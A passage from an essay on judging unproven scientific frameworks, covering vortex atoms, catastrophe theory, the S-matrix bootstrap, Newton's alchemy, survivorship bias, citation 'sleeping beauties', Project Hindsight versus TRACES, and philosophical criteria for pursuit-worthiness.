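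Each of the three frames gave results immediately. Boole had a working procedure, and Turing and Bell each had a proof of something that others in their field had wanted to know or had wrongly taken for granted. A funder who put affordances first could have supported all three from the start, provided that a proof or a new method of calculation counted as an affordance. A funder who insisted on a device would have rejected all three, although the devices in Boole's and Turing's cases would probably have been built anyway.

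## Promising frames that failed

A funder who backed Boole, Turing and Bell for their early results would also have backed the theory that atoms are whirling rings of fluid. That theory gave British mathematicians good problems for thirty years but never correctly described any atom. Historians of science can easily leave out such frames because there is no later success to explain. But without them, nobody can tell whether the attractive features of the successful frames were just as common among the failures.

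### Vortex atoms

In the 1860s chemists needed atoms that never wear out and come in several dozen fixed kinds. Physicists had found that each element gives off light of particular colours when heated, which suggested that its atoms vibrate, but a perfectly hard atom has no parts that could vibrate. William Thomson, the Glasgow physicist later known as Lord Kelvin, complained that believers in hard atoms explained the properties of matter only by assuming that atoms already had them.

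In 1858 Hermann von Helmholtz proved that whirling motion is permanent in a perfect fluid, one that is frictionless and incompressible. A thin tube of such fluid, spinning about its long axis, cannot end inside the fluid, so it must either reach the boundary or close into a ring. Nothing in the fluid can create or destroy the ring, and its cross-sectional area multiplied by its rate of spin never changes. The ring cannot cut through itself or another ring, so if it is knotted it stays knotted.

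In January 1867 Peter Guthrie Tait showed his friend Thomson smoke rings that bounced apart and quivered like rubber when they collided. Within weeks Thomson proposed, in *On Vortex Atoms*, that atoms are rings of this kind in a perfect fluid that fills all space. Different knots and links would make different elements. Sodium's yellow light consists of two colours with almost the same frequency, so Thomson suggested that a sodium atom is two nearly equal rings joined like links in a chain.

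One fluid thus seemed able to explain why atoms last, why there are many kinds, why they emit particular colours and why gases are springy. *The Vortex Atom* (Kragh, 2002) quotes Maxwell praising the theory because its supporters could not rescue it by inventing new forces. Once a ring is moving, the laws of fluids determine everything it does. More than a dozen mathematicians and physicists, mostly trained at Cambridge, worked on the theory. The young J. J. Thomson (no relation to William) won a Cambridge prize for calculating how vortex rings affect each other. He found that up to six equal vortices can circulate steadily around a circle but seven cannot, and he built a theory of chemical bonding on linked rings.

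Nobody working on the vortex theory of atoms found a satisfactory way to make the rings attract each other as gravity requires. Maxwell pointed out in 1877 that a ring can vibrate in infinitely many ways, so a gas of rings would absorb heat into its vibrations without limit. The theory could not drop these vibrations, because it needed a great many of them to explain the colours of light. J. J. Thomson replied that heat does not spread evenly over all the possible motions. But a vortex ring also grows wider and slows down when it gains energy, so his molecules would move more slowly in a hotter gas. Osborne Reynolds objected in 1883 that sound travels faster in a hotter gas, which is hard to explain if the molecules are slowing down.

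The Irish physicist George FitzGerald pointed out another problem in 1896. A mercury atom weighs about 200 times as much as a hydrogen atom. If atoms were thin rings, the mercury atom would need a radius about 14 times as large and a volume about 2,800 times as large, which did not fit what chemists knew about atomic sizes. FitzGerald kept the theory and suggested that thick rings, spheres or worm-shaped vortices might do better. Kragh observes that by this stage the theory explained too much, because it could have accommodated any atomic weight. It had therefore lost the rigidity that Maxwell admired.

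William Thomson abandoned vortex atoms in about 1887, partly because he had come to believe that even a simple ring is unstable. No experiment had clearly refuted the theory, and Kragh calls its end "abandonment by exhaustion". Its defenders kept asking for more time. A reviewer in the 1880s said the theory was still in its infancy, and the mathematician William Hicks argued in 1895 that nobody could test it until the mathematics improved. A request for more time would also have been sound in 1895 for Riemann's geometry, which Einstein used in general relativity twenty years later, so a funder could not have dismissed Hicks just for asking.

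The most lasting by-product was Tait's work on knots. If every element is a different knot, the natural question is how many knots there are. Tait sorted them by the fewest crossings needed to draw them flat. The simplest, the trefoil, has three. By 1877 he had covered the 14 knots with seven crossings or fewer (counting a knot and its mirror image as one, and leaving out knots made by tying simpler ones in a row). By 1885 he and two other enthusiasts had reached ten crossings. The later papers do not mention vortex atoms. Mathematicians turned knot theory into a large subject, with uses in physics and in the study of DNA. J. J. Thomson also reused his stability calculations in 1904 for a model of the atom made of electrons.

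A funder of the vortex theory of atoms could fairly claim some credit for the knot tables. But the study of knots did not depend on that false theory, since the German mathematician Johann Listing had already written about knots in 1847. Paying a mathematician to study knots directly would have been cheaper.

### Catastrophe theory

Catastrophe theory went from magazine covers to disgrace in a few years, much faster than vortex atoms faded. The French mathematician René Thom introduced it to a wide audience in a 1972 book. The theory describes how a gradually changing cause can have a sudden effect, as when a beam under a growing load snaps from one shape to another. In his 1976 Scientific American article *Catastrophe Theory*, Zeeman argued that it could finally give the "inexact" sciences a mathematical language.

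Thom's theorem applies to a system that always settles where some function, called its potential, is at a local minimum, like a ball resting in a valley. If at most four outside factors control the shape of the valleys, the jumps come in just seven basic types. With two factors, *a* and *b*, the most complicated type is the cusp, whose potential is

*V* = ¼*x*⁴ − ½*bx*² − *ax*

Here *x* describes the state of the system. The ball can rest only where the slope is zero, which means

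*x*³ − *bx* − *a* = 0

If *b* is negative, there is a single valley and *x* changes smoothly with *a*. If *b* is 3, there are two valleys whenever *a* lies between −2 and 2. Suppose *a* starts at −3 and slowly rises. The system sits in the left-hand valley, and at *a* = 0 it has reached *x* = −1.73. At *a* = 2 that valley flattens out at *x* = −1 and disappears, so the system jumps to *x* = 2. If *a* then falls, the system stays in the right-hand valley until *a* = −2, where it drops from *x* = 1 to *x* = −2. For other positive values of *b*, the jumps happen where 27*a*² = 4*b*³, a curve whose sharp point gives the cusp its name.

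Zeeman's best-known example is a dog that is both angry and frightened. Such a dog will probably either attack or run away. Here *a* is roughly the excess of rage over fear, *b* is their combined strength, and *x* is how aggressively the dog behaves. If an attacking dog gradually becomes more afraid, it keeps attacking for a while after its fear exceeds its rage, and then suddenly flees. Zeeman offered similar models of wars, stock market crashes, self-pity and anorexia.

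Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked these applications in *Nature* in 1977. In a follow-up, *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978), they took a model of war as their example and argued that many such models are "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist". Zeeman's model of the dog seems open to the same objection, because he began with two likely kinds of behaviour and drew a surface with two sheets to match. Thom's theorem also cannot predict how much fear will turn the dog around, because it describes the surface only up to a smooth stretching of the axes.

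Quantifying a model did not necessarily improve it. Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, describes Zeeman's model of disturbances at Gartree prison in England in 1972, which measured "alienation" by adding punishments to segregation, and "tension" by adding up sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits. Rosser is sympathetic to the theory but accepts most of the criticism of this study. He also agrees that many models lacked the potential function the theorem requires, and that others wrongly used time as a control variable.

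Physics allows a more exact test of the cusp, which Zeeman used to describe the change between liquid and gas, based on Johannes van der Waals's nineteenth-century equation. Above a critical temperature, the difference between liquid and gas disappears. Setting *a* = 0 in the equation for the cusp gives *x* = ±√*b*, so the difference in density should shrink as the square root of the distance from that temperature. At a hundredth of the distance, it should be a tenth as large. Measurements from well before 1976 had shown that it shrinks more slowly, to a little over a fifth. The cusp gets the general picture right but the rate wrong because it leaves out the large random fluctuations in density near the critical point.

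The critics made mistakes too. Zeeman's model of the stock market has some traders who know what shares are worth and others, trend-followers, who buy because prices are rising. The market becomes unstable when there are too many trend-followers. Zahler and Sussmann called the model unscientific because the trend-followers did not have rational expectations, a standard assumption in economics at the time. In October 1987, American share prices fell 22 per cent in a single day. Rosser reports that models with both kinds of trader have since become common, and that their makers increasingly cite Zeeman.

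Much of the mathematics was sound and is still in use. The physicist Michael Berry, who answered the critics with *In support of catastrophe theory* (1977), applied Thom's classification to caustics, such as the bright curves that sunlight makes in a coffee cup. Ecologists use folds and cusps to study how fish stocks collapse. Rosser found a 2003 paper on polluted lakes that relies on a cusp from Thom's book but never uses the word "catastrophe". The theory has been a respectable tool, but Zeeman had promised much more.

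Thom conceded in 1983 that the main criticism of catastrophe theory's practical value was "in essence well founded", but he defended the theory as a way of understanding reality and classifying analogous situations. Even a funder who put understanding first might have hesitated, because it is not clear that knowing a frightened dog and a falling stock market fit the same diagram helps anyone understand either.

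### The bootstrap and its revival

By 1960 physicists had discovered dozens of particles subject to the strong force, which holds the atomic nucleus together, but they had no theory that could calculate its effects. Quantum field theory worked very well for electricity, where it gives an answer as a series of shrinking corrections, but for the strong force the corrections did not shrink. Geoffrey Chew, at Berkeley, proposed giving up both fields and fundamental particles and working only with the S-matrix, a table giving the probability that any set of particles going into a collision comes out as any other set. Chew hoped that a few general principles would allow only one such table, an idea known as the bootstrap.

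One of the principles is that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one. Take two particles that can only bounce off each other, with a fixed amount of angular momentum. A complex number *f* = *u* + *iv* describes the scattering, and the principle requires

*v* = *u*² + *v*²

This is the equation of a circle with radius ½. So a physicist who knows nothing about the force still knows that *f* lies on this circle and that its size cannot exceed 1. Other principles connect collisions at different energies, and connect each collision to one in which an incoming particle is replaced by an outgoing antiparticle.

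The leading example was the rho meson, a short-lived particle that breaks up into two pions. Two pions can attract each other by exchanging a rho, and this attraction might hold them together briefly as a rho. The calculated mass of the rho has to equal the mass assumed at the start, and this requirement might be enough to determine it. Rough calculations in the early 1960s produced such a particle, but its properties did not match the real rho's well. Better calculations had to include more and more particles and soon became unmanageable.

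Chew predicted in 1961 that field theory would fade away as an account of the strong force, and for some years many of the best young theorists agreed. Then experimenters at Stanford fired electrons at protons and found small, hard objects inside them. In 1973 David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer showed that in one kind of field theory the force gets weaker at short distances, so the corrections do shrink there. That theory, quantum chromodynamics, treats protons and rho mesons as made of quarks. Within a few years it displaced the bootstrap. A historian writing in 1980 would have listed Chew's programme among the dead ends.

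A historian writing today would probably not call the bootstrap a failure. Gabriele Veneziano was looking for an S-matrix that satisfied its principles when he wrote down the 1968 formula that led to string theory. Theorists now use its rule about probabilities to simplify calculations in quantum chromodynamics. The most striking success came in the study of critical points. At its critical temperature, a fluid looks the same at every magnification, and so does a magnet that is about to lose its magnetism. In the 1970s Alexander Polyakov and others suggested that this symmetry, together with consistency conditions like Chew's, might determine how such materials behave. In 2008 Riccardo Rattazzi and colleagues found a way to use a computer to rule out sets of values that break the conditions. By 2016 physicists had narrowed the possibilities enough to calculate that the difference in density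 between liquid and gas shrinks as the 0.3264 power of the distance from the critical temperature. This agrees with experiment, whereas the cusp gives a power of 0.5.

Whether a research program counts as a dead end therefore depends on when it is judged and which part of it is judged. Chew's claim that no strongly interacting particle is more fundamental than any other is no closer to acceptance than it was in 1980. The strategy of deriving numbers from consistency alone survived because researchers applied it to an easier problem and had much faster computers. A funder who stopped paying for rho meson calculations in 1975 made a sensible decision, but would have been wrong to conclude that the strategy could never work anywhere.

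### Newton's alchemy

The failure of alchemy can't be blamed on careless or untalented researchers, as failed frames often are, because Isaac Newton spent about 25 years on it while also producing the *Principia*. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who bought many of Newton's unpublished papers, called him "the last of the magicians" and insisted that the esoteric manuscripts show the same careful learning and accurate method as the published science.

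Alchemists held that all metals are made of a few shared ingredients and ripen slowly in the earth, so a skilled worker should be able to turn one into another. This was reasonable in 1670, when nobody had a list of elements, furnaces turned dull rocks into bright metals, and Robert Boyle, one of the best chemists of the age, took the idea seriously. Newton wrote roughly a million words on the subject and ran his own furnaces in Cambridge. He compared recipes from different authors, tried them and recorded the proportions, including those for melting iron with antimony ore to get a metal with a star-shaped crystal pattern on its surface.

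None of this could have produced gold. Chemical reactions rearrange the outer parts of atoms, while changing one element into another means changing the nucleus, which typically takes about a million times more energy. In 1941, 250 years later, physicists in the United States did turn mercury into radioactive gold by bombarding it with neutrons, but they used nothing from the alchemists except the goal. A later success counts in favour of an old frame only if people needed the frame to reach it, so this one is not a delayed payoff for alchemy. The bootstrap is different because those who revived it used its principles.

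Alchemy may have helped Newton in other ways. The historian William Newman argues that the alchemists' habit of taking substances apart and putting them back together encouraged Newton to do the same with white light. Betty Jo Dobbs thought alchemy made it easier for him to accept a force that acts across empty space. Both suggestions are plausible but very hard to test.

Newton's case is awkward for anyone who would fund talented people and let them choose their own problems. A patron who followed that rule in 1670 would have paid for his alchemy as well as his mechanics. The *Principia* was valuable enough to justify the money wasted on alchemy, but the patron could not have predicted from Newton's talent and care which of the two frames would work.

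### Survivorship bias and base rates

Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing conclusions from only the cases that lasted. Someone who studies Copernicus, Hamilton and Einstein will notice that their frames were elegant and may decide that elegance is a good sign. To judge whether it is, they would also need to know how many failed frames were elegant and how rare success is.

Suppose, for illustration, that scientists propose 1,000 new frames and 10 turn out to be fruitful. Suppose also that 80% of the fruitful frames look elegant at the start, and so do 20% of the rest.

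| | Elegant | Not elegant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not fruitful | 198 | 792 | 990 |
| Total | 206 | 794 | 1,000 |

Of the 206 elegant frames, 8 are fruitful. An elegant frame therefore has only about a 4% chance of being fruitful, even though most fruitful frames are elegant.

Now suppose that history books describe all 10 successes but only 20 of the failures, 4 of which are elegant. Readers will see 12 elegant frames, 8 of them fruitful, and conclude that an elegant frame has a 67% chance of being fruitful. That estimate will be about 17 times too high, even if the books describe every case accurately.

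Elegance has some value as a filter on these numbers. A funder who chose frames at random would pay for 100 on average to get one success, while a funder who chose only elegant ones would pay for about 26. The second funder gains overall if one success is worth more than 26 grants, but would miss 2 of the 10 fruitful frames.

A second sign with the same 80% and 20% rates would raise the chance from 4% to about 14%, but only if it were independent of the first. The history of vortex atoms suggests that support from eminent scientists is not independent, because the theory's elegance was a large part of what attracted its eminent supporters. Albert Michelson, known for the 1887 ether experiment, wrote in 1903 that the vortex theory "ought to be true even if it is not".

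## How often and how late do ideas pay off?

Nobody knows what fraction of new frames turn out to be fruitful, because nobody has a list that includes the failures. Researchers have instead studied two things that are easier to find. Some look for scientific papers that had almost no citations for years and then many. Others start with a finished product, such as a missile or a drug, and trace it back to the research behind it. Both groups have found delays of twenty years or more, but their results depend heavily on where they start and stop counting.

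### Sleeping beauties

A *sleeping beauty* is a paper that scientists hardly cite for years and then suddenly cite a great deal. Anthony van Raan, a Dutch specialist in citation statistics, introduced the name in 2004. That same year, Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, and Wolfgang Glänzel called delayed recognition a myth. *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) recounts that Garfield and Glänzel based this claim on about half a million papers from 1980. They had concluded that nearly all significant research is well cited within three to five years.

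Part of the disagreement is about how long a paper has to sleep, and how famous it has to become, before it counts. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided choosing a threshold by giving every paper a score, which they call the beauty coefficient, *B*. Plot a paper's citations in each year after publication, and draw a straight line from the year of publication to the year with the most citations. If *c*ₜ is the number of citations in year *t* and the peak comes in year *m*, the height of the line is

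*ℓ*ₜ = *c*₀ + (*c*ₘ − *c*₀)*t*/*m*

The score adds up how far the paper falls below the line each year until the peak:

*B* = Σ (*ℓ*ₜ − *c*ₜ)/max(1, *c*ₜ), summed from *t* = 0 to *t* = *m*

Here max(1, *c*ₜ) means *c*ₜ or 1, whichever is larger. Dividing by it reduces the score of a paper that already had several citations in its early years. For a made-up paper that peaks in its sixth year with 12 citations, the line rises by 2 a year:

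| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Height of line | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Contribution to *B* | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The bottom row adds up to *B* = 18. The paper "awakens" in year 5, when the gap between the line and the citations is widest. A paper whose citations rise steadily along the line scores 0. A paper with no citations until year 50, and 100 in that year, scores 2,450.

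Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for 22.4 million papers from the natural and social sciences, published over more than a century. The scores tail off smoothly, with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so any count of sleeping beauties depends on an arbitrary cut-off. The top 1% of papers score at least 33 and the top thousand at least 318. The highest score, 11,600, belongs to a 1906 paper on how substances in a solution stick to surfaces, which awoke in 2002. The second-highest belongs to a 1958 paper on how to make graphite oxide, which awoke in 2007, a few years after physicists isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick that chemists can make from graphite oxide.

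For about 80% of the top thousand papers, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other fields. Ke and colleagues suggest that a whole community in another discipline suddenly finds such a paper relevant, much as telephone engineers did with Boole's algebra. The figure is only indirect evidence for this, because it covers all of a paper's citations and not just those that woke it. Ke and colleagues also assigned papers to fields by journal, so when materials scientists cite a chemistry paper, the citations count as coming from another field. The scores also favour recent awakenings. Thirteen of the top fifteen papers awoke after 1990, when scientists were publishing far more papers than before and a rediscovered paper could collect far more citations in a year.

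### The odds that a neglected paper wakes up

Scientific papers that are neglected for their first decade rarely become well cited in their second. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) looked for papers that averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then at least five a year for the next ten. About a million physics papers published from 1980 onwards met the first condition, and 389 of them, or one in 2,700, also met the second. The rate was one in 4,400 in chemistry and one in 3,100 in engineering and computer science.

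More than half of the sleeping beauties van Raan found were application-oriented. One is a 1994 theoretical paper on flat honeycomb sheets of silicon, by two researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT. It drew few citations for almost 15 years, until people working on graphene took an interest. Van Raan judged whether work was application-oriented largely from its journal, its field and its authors' employers, so the finding describes the kind of research, not whether anyone had applied it.

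*Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) looked for medical papers that received at most one citation a year for five years, then at least five a year for the next five. Of roughly 4.3 million papers with few early citations, 5,247 met this test, or about one in 800. Longer delays were much rarer. In the most recent data, doubling the length of the quiet period cut the number of papers that later gained recognition by a factor of about eight.

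By 2017, patents had cited 12.6% of the papers that slept for five years. In almost half of those cases, the first citing patent appeared while scientists were still ignoring the paper. Inventors can therefore find a use for work before other scientists notice it, and a funder who looks only at academic citations would miss this. Van Raan and Winnink also report that, among papers that patents ever cited, the share with a first patent citation within five years rose from about a quarter in the 1980s to 70–80% in the 2000s. Part of that rise is probably an artefact, because a paper from 2007 had only ten years to pick up a late first citation, compared with 35 for a paper from 1982.

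### Can chance produce a sleeping beauty?

Some papers may go unnoticed for years and then become widely cited through luck alone. In *A mathematical theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury simulated scientists who pick a few recent papers at random, cite them, and copy some of their references. About a tenth of all references go to papers from the previous year, and the rest are copied. Each citation a paper gets in one year then leads to an average of 0.9 citations the next year, so citations to most papers dwindle. But the numbers fluctuate, and a paper can get one or two citations a year for a decade before its citations happen to multiply. If some papers are also more attractive than others and the literature grows by 5% a year, citations to the most attractive papers can keep growing. One simulated paper was rarely cited for ten years and then cited more and more, like a discovery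 ahead of its time.

Ke and colleagues tested simpler versions of the chance explanation on physics papers. They shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's total and letting no paper cite a later one. The highest score in the shuffled data was 30, whereas one real paper from 1951 scored 1,722. A second model, in which papers attract citations in proportion to those they already have, also produced scores far below the real ones. Neither model lets papers differ in attractiveness, so these tests don't rule out Simkin and Roychowdhury's version. However, in that version a paper that goes a year without a citation never gets another, so it can't explain papers that were cited again after such a gap. Chance probably accounts for many of the papers that were overlooked for five or ten years, but few of those overlooked for fifty.

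Whether a milder case counts as a sleeping beauty also depends on the database. Mir and Ausloos asked whether Garfield's own 1980 paper on delayed recognition was one. Other researchers cited it 10 times in 25 years, then 20 times between 2007 and 2010, so Mir and Ausloos conclude that it slept for 28 years. When they looked it up, Scopus listed 45 citations, Web of Science 93 and Google Scholar 205. An awakening of five citations a year could easily appear in one database and not in another.

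### Hindsight and TRACES

The US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963. In 1965 it set up Project Hindsight to find out what made such research useful. Teams of military scientists and engineers examined 20 systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. They compared each system with the older equipment it replaced, looked for new science or technology behind the improvements, and interviewed people until they reached whoever had the original idea. They called each advance an "event", meaning a new idea and the first work showing it was feasible.

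The teams documented 710 events. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, reported in 1967 that 91% were technology and 9% were science. Only two events, or 0.3%, came from undirected research, which scientists do to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem.

The project's final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), also gives the time between research and use. Results from basic research on an assigned problem reached a weapons system after about nine years, while some results from undirected research took 20 years or more. But the teams counted only events after 1945, and most of the systems dated from the 1950s and early 1960s, so research that takes more than 20 years to become useful could hardly have appeared in the count. The report warns readers not to draw conclusions about the value of fundamental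 science. It notes that people who knew no wave mechanics were unlikely to have invented the transistor, yet wave mechanics fell outside the period because Schrödinger published it in 1926.

Because Hindsight compared new systems with older equipment, it also excluded any science that the older equipment already used. It gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted the same as a better way to make a casing.

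Scientists objected at once. *Physics Today*'s report *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study* describes federal officials who doubted that Project Hindsight was relevant to basic research in general. The officials were considering a similar study of how well research produces new concepts for science itself, which would have been closer to a study of frames.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of America's undirected research, commissioned a study that reached a different answer. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) follows five innovations back to their origins: magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a way of studying molecules by trapping them in frozen gas. It concludes that all five originated in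 "nonmission" research, its term for work done without special regard to any application. The history of ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with the first commercial use in the early 1950s.

| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 military systems | 5 civilian innovations |
| Earliest events | 1945 | 1850s |
| Last events | During development of the system | First introduction of the product |
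| Number of events | 710 | About 340 |
| Undirected or nonmission research | 0.3% | About 70% |

The usual explanation for the gap between 0.3% and 70% is the difference in look-back periods, which the TRACES figures allow us to check roughly. Of every 100 events in TRACES, about 70 were nonmission research, 20 were research for a particular application, and 10 were development. 70% of the nonmission events and 38% of the events in research for an application happened at least 20 years before the innovation. A team that looked back only 20 years would therefore have found 21 nonmission events, about 12 in research for an application, and at most 10 in development. The nonmission share would have fallen from 70% to about half, still far above 0.3%.

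The choice of cases must therefore explain much of the difference. Hindsight studied improvements to existing weapons and included events that happened during their development. For the Minuteman II missile, 60% of the events happened after development had begun. TRACES counted events only until each product first appeared, which left out later engineering. Two of its five cases, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, are also scientific tools, so their scientific origins are unsurprising. The two studies also used different definitions, and each TRACES team classified events using its own judgement.

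Lane (2023), in *H – Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the National Science Foundation of using very unscientific studies to discredit an objective one, Project Hindsight. The criticism is partly fair, since the five cases were hand-picked, but Hindsight's weapons were not a random sample either. Each agency also found that the research it paid for mattered most. Hindsight traced about 85% of the new knowledge in its weapons to defence funding.

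Hindsight found that four groups of scientific events, in information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors, mattered to an unusually large number of weapons. Most of that research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew exactly what problems design engineers faced. A simple division into directed and undirected research would hide this combination. Hindsight also found that several important contributions came from scientists who disagreed with their peers about which approach to take, moved elsewhere and found new funding. Because it looked only at research that engineers had used, it doesn't show how many scientists did the same and failed.

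### Medicine and patents

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, ran the best-known tracing study in medicine and published it in *Science* in 1976. They asked specialists to choose the ten most important advances in treating heart and lung disease since the early 1940s, such as open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. With consultants' help, they then picked 529 key articles that made those advances possible. About 62% of the articles reported basic research, which they defined as research into how living things or drugs work. In 41% of the articles, the researchers showed no interest in any medical problem.

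If 62% of the articles were basic research and only 41% had no medical aim, at least 21% were basic research with a medical aim. Like Hindsight's four groups, the scientists who wrote those articles wanted to understand something and knew why it might matter.

The study's weakness is that its results depend on which articles the experts considered essential. Jonathan Grant and colleagues tried to repeat it in 2003 for the intensive care of newborn babies, and judged the original method neither repeatable nor reliable. When they followed citations instead, only between 2% and 21% of the underlying research counted as basic, depending on the definition. A range that wide suggests that the method affects the result at least as much as the subject does, though newborn care may draw less on basic research than heart surgery does.

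Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used citations instead of expert judgement in a 2017 study, also in *Science*. They linked 4.8 million US patents to 32 million research articles through their references. An article that a patent cites is one step away from the patent, an article cited by that article is two steps away, and so on. They found that 80% of the articles with at least one citation eventually led to a patent, and that 61% of patents led back to an article. Computer science tended to be close to patents and mathematics far from them.

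The 80% figure is much weaker evidence of usefulness than it sounds, because citations branch quickly. Suppose ten later articles cite each article, and patents cite one article in a thousand. Within three steps, an article has 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 descendants. If patents picked articles at random, the chance that at least one descendant had a patent citation would be about 67%, even if the original article contributed nothing to the invention. Patent references are also an imperfect record, because their main purpose is to establish what is new in an invention, and patent examiners add some of them. Many discoveries never reach a patent, and by one estimate universities patent barely a tenth of theirs.

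### Late citations and late uses

Citations can be a poor guide to when an idea became useful. The 1935 paper in which Einstein and two colleagues argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete has a beauty coefficient of 2,258, and Ke and colleagues date its awakening, when its citations surged, to 1994. That was 30 years after the paper's first major use, in Bell's theorem. By then, Freedman and Clauser had tested the theorem experimentally, 22 years earlier, and Ekert had used Bell's inequality to design a way of sharing secret keys.

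Citation counts can also miss uses of a frame, because the more widely it is accepted, the less reason people have to cite the paper that introduced it. Citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a way of summarising many measurements with a few, took off only in 2002. Statisticians had already used the method for decades, often citing later accounts of it. Similarly, Simkin and Roychowdhury point out that hardly anyone who uses Euler's gamma function, a standard tool in mathematics, cites Euler.

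Failed frames are even harder to find in these numbers. The tracing studies all start with something that worked, so they have survivorship bias by design. Citation studies include neglected papers, which is how van Raan could calculate his odds, but they count papers, and one frame can produce many. The vortex theory of atoms produced dozens, some of them well cited at the time, so one in 2,700 is not the chance that such a theory will succeed. To estimate that chance, someone would have to list all the frames that scientists proposed in a given decade, regardless of how they turned out. A list for the 1860s would have to include both vortex atoms and Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism.

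## Criteria for judging a theory before it has results

Since nobody knows how often new frames succeed, a funder has to judge each one by its features or its early record. Philosophers of science use the term *pursuit-worthiness* for how much an undeveloped theory deserves time and money. They have proposed many criteria for it, and vortex atoms would have met several of them.

### Acceptance and pursuit

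In 1977, Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it "as if it were true", for example when deciding whether a drug is safe enough to give to a volunteer. Pursuing a theory means developing, applying and testing it. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, explains that Laudan was answering a problem raised by the philosopher Paul Feyerabend. A new theory has nearly always passed fewer tests than the one it might replace. If scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, no new theory could ever gather enough evidence to replace it.

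Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, applied the distinction to Copernicus. Sixteenth-century astronomers could rationally work on his theory, but they had better reasons to accept Ptolemy's or Tycho's. Laudan thought the same of Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, which geologists in the 1930s could reasonably explore but not accept. The later success of these theories doesn't change that judgment, because what people should accept depends on the evidence they have at the time. Laudan admitted that this might look like "having my cake and eating it, too", and said he had designed the distinction to do exactly that.

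Scientists have long worked with theories they did not believe. Whitt (1990), in *Theory Pursuit*, describes nineteenth-century chemists who built their research on atoms in this way. One of them, Edward Frankland, did not want to be thought a "blind believer" and used the theory "as a useful ladder".

Barry Marshall and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize for their work on the idea that bacteria cause many stomach ulcers. In 1980 doctors blamed excess acid, and a well-known 1954 study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, argues that Marshall and Warren were rational to pursue their idea even while the evidence was against it, because some reasons for working on a theory are not evidence that it is true. Testability is one of these reasons. Most testable theories are false, but researchers also learn from a clear negative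 result.

The distinction explains how someone can rationally work on a theory they have no reason to believe. It doesn't help anyone choose which theory to work on, since the supporters of any theory can say they are only pursuing it.

Whether a theory is worth pursuing also depends on who is deciding. A scientist deciding what to work on usually has to pick one theory, but a funder can ask whether science would benefit if somebody worked on it, and can answer yes for several rivals at once. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Kuhn and the Question of Pursuit Worthiness*, think that Kuhn neglected the funder's question. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, go further and treat every claim about pursuit as having three variables: it is rational for *Y* to pursue *X* if doing so serves the goals *Z*. A defence ministry and a mathematics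 department have different goals, so they could reach opposite verdicts on the same theory and both be right.

### Judging a theory by its record

Laudan judges whether a theory is worth pursuing by the rate at which it solves problems. Suppose an old theory has solved 100 problems and solves one more each year, while a new theory has solved five and solves three more each year. If the problems are equally important, scientists should accept the old theory but can rationally pursue the new one.

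Counting solved problems is hard when people disagree about what counts as a solution. *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* (Koertge 1981) describes two imaginary inmates of a madhouse. One wants to know why he is Napoleon. The other explains that Napoleon was the greatest person who ever lived, and so is he. The answer satisfies both of them, so by their standards they have solved a problem, and they can go on to solve more. Laudan replied that people cannot adopt whatever standards they like, because at any given time some methods are better argued for than others. This seems a good answer for physics, but it helps less in a young field whose members disagree about which methods are sound.

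A more damaging objection is that a theory's rate of progress depends on how many people work on it. Duerr and Fischer (*Rationally warranted promise*, 2025) point out that general relativity stagnated between about 1925 and 1955, when it was outside the mainstream of physics, and then revived. Laudan's rule does not strictly rule out pursuing it during that period, because he said a high rate was sufficient to justify pursuit, not necessary. But a funder who ranked theories by their rate of progress would have put general relativity near the bottom for thirty years.

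In the 1880s, the chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff made the mistake of judging a theory by its results so far. According to Whitt, he compared the theory that gases consist of moving molecules to an investment that barely earned the 4% interest then available, and concluded that it was unpromising. By about 1910, experiments on particles jiggling in liquids had convinced most scientists that molecules exist.

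Lakatos looked at how scientists change a theory when it runs into problems. On his account, they work in research programmes, each with a core that its members refuse to give up and a belt of other assumptions that they can adjust. A programme is *progressive* if the adjustments lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions turn out to be true, and *degenerating* if the adjustments only account for facts already known.

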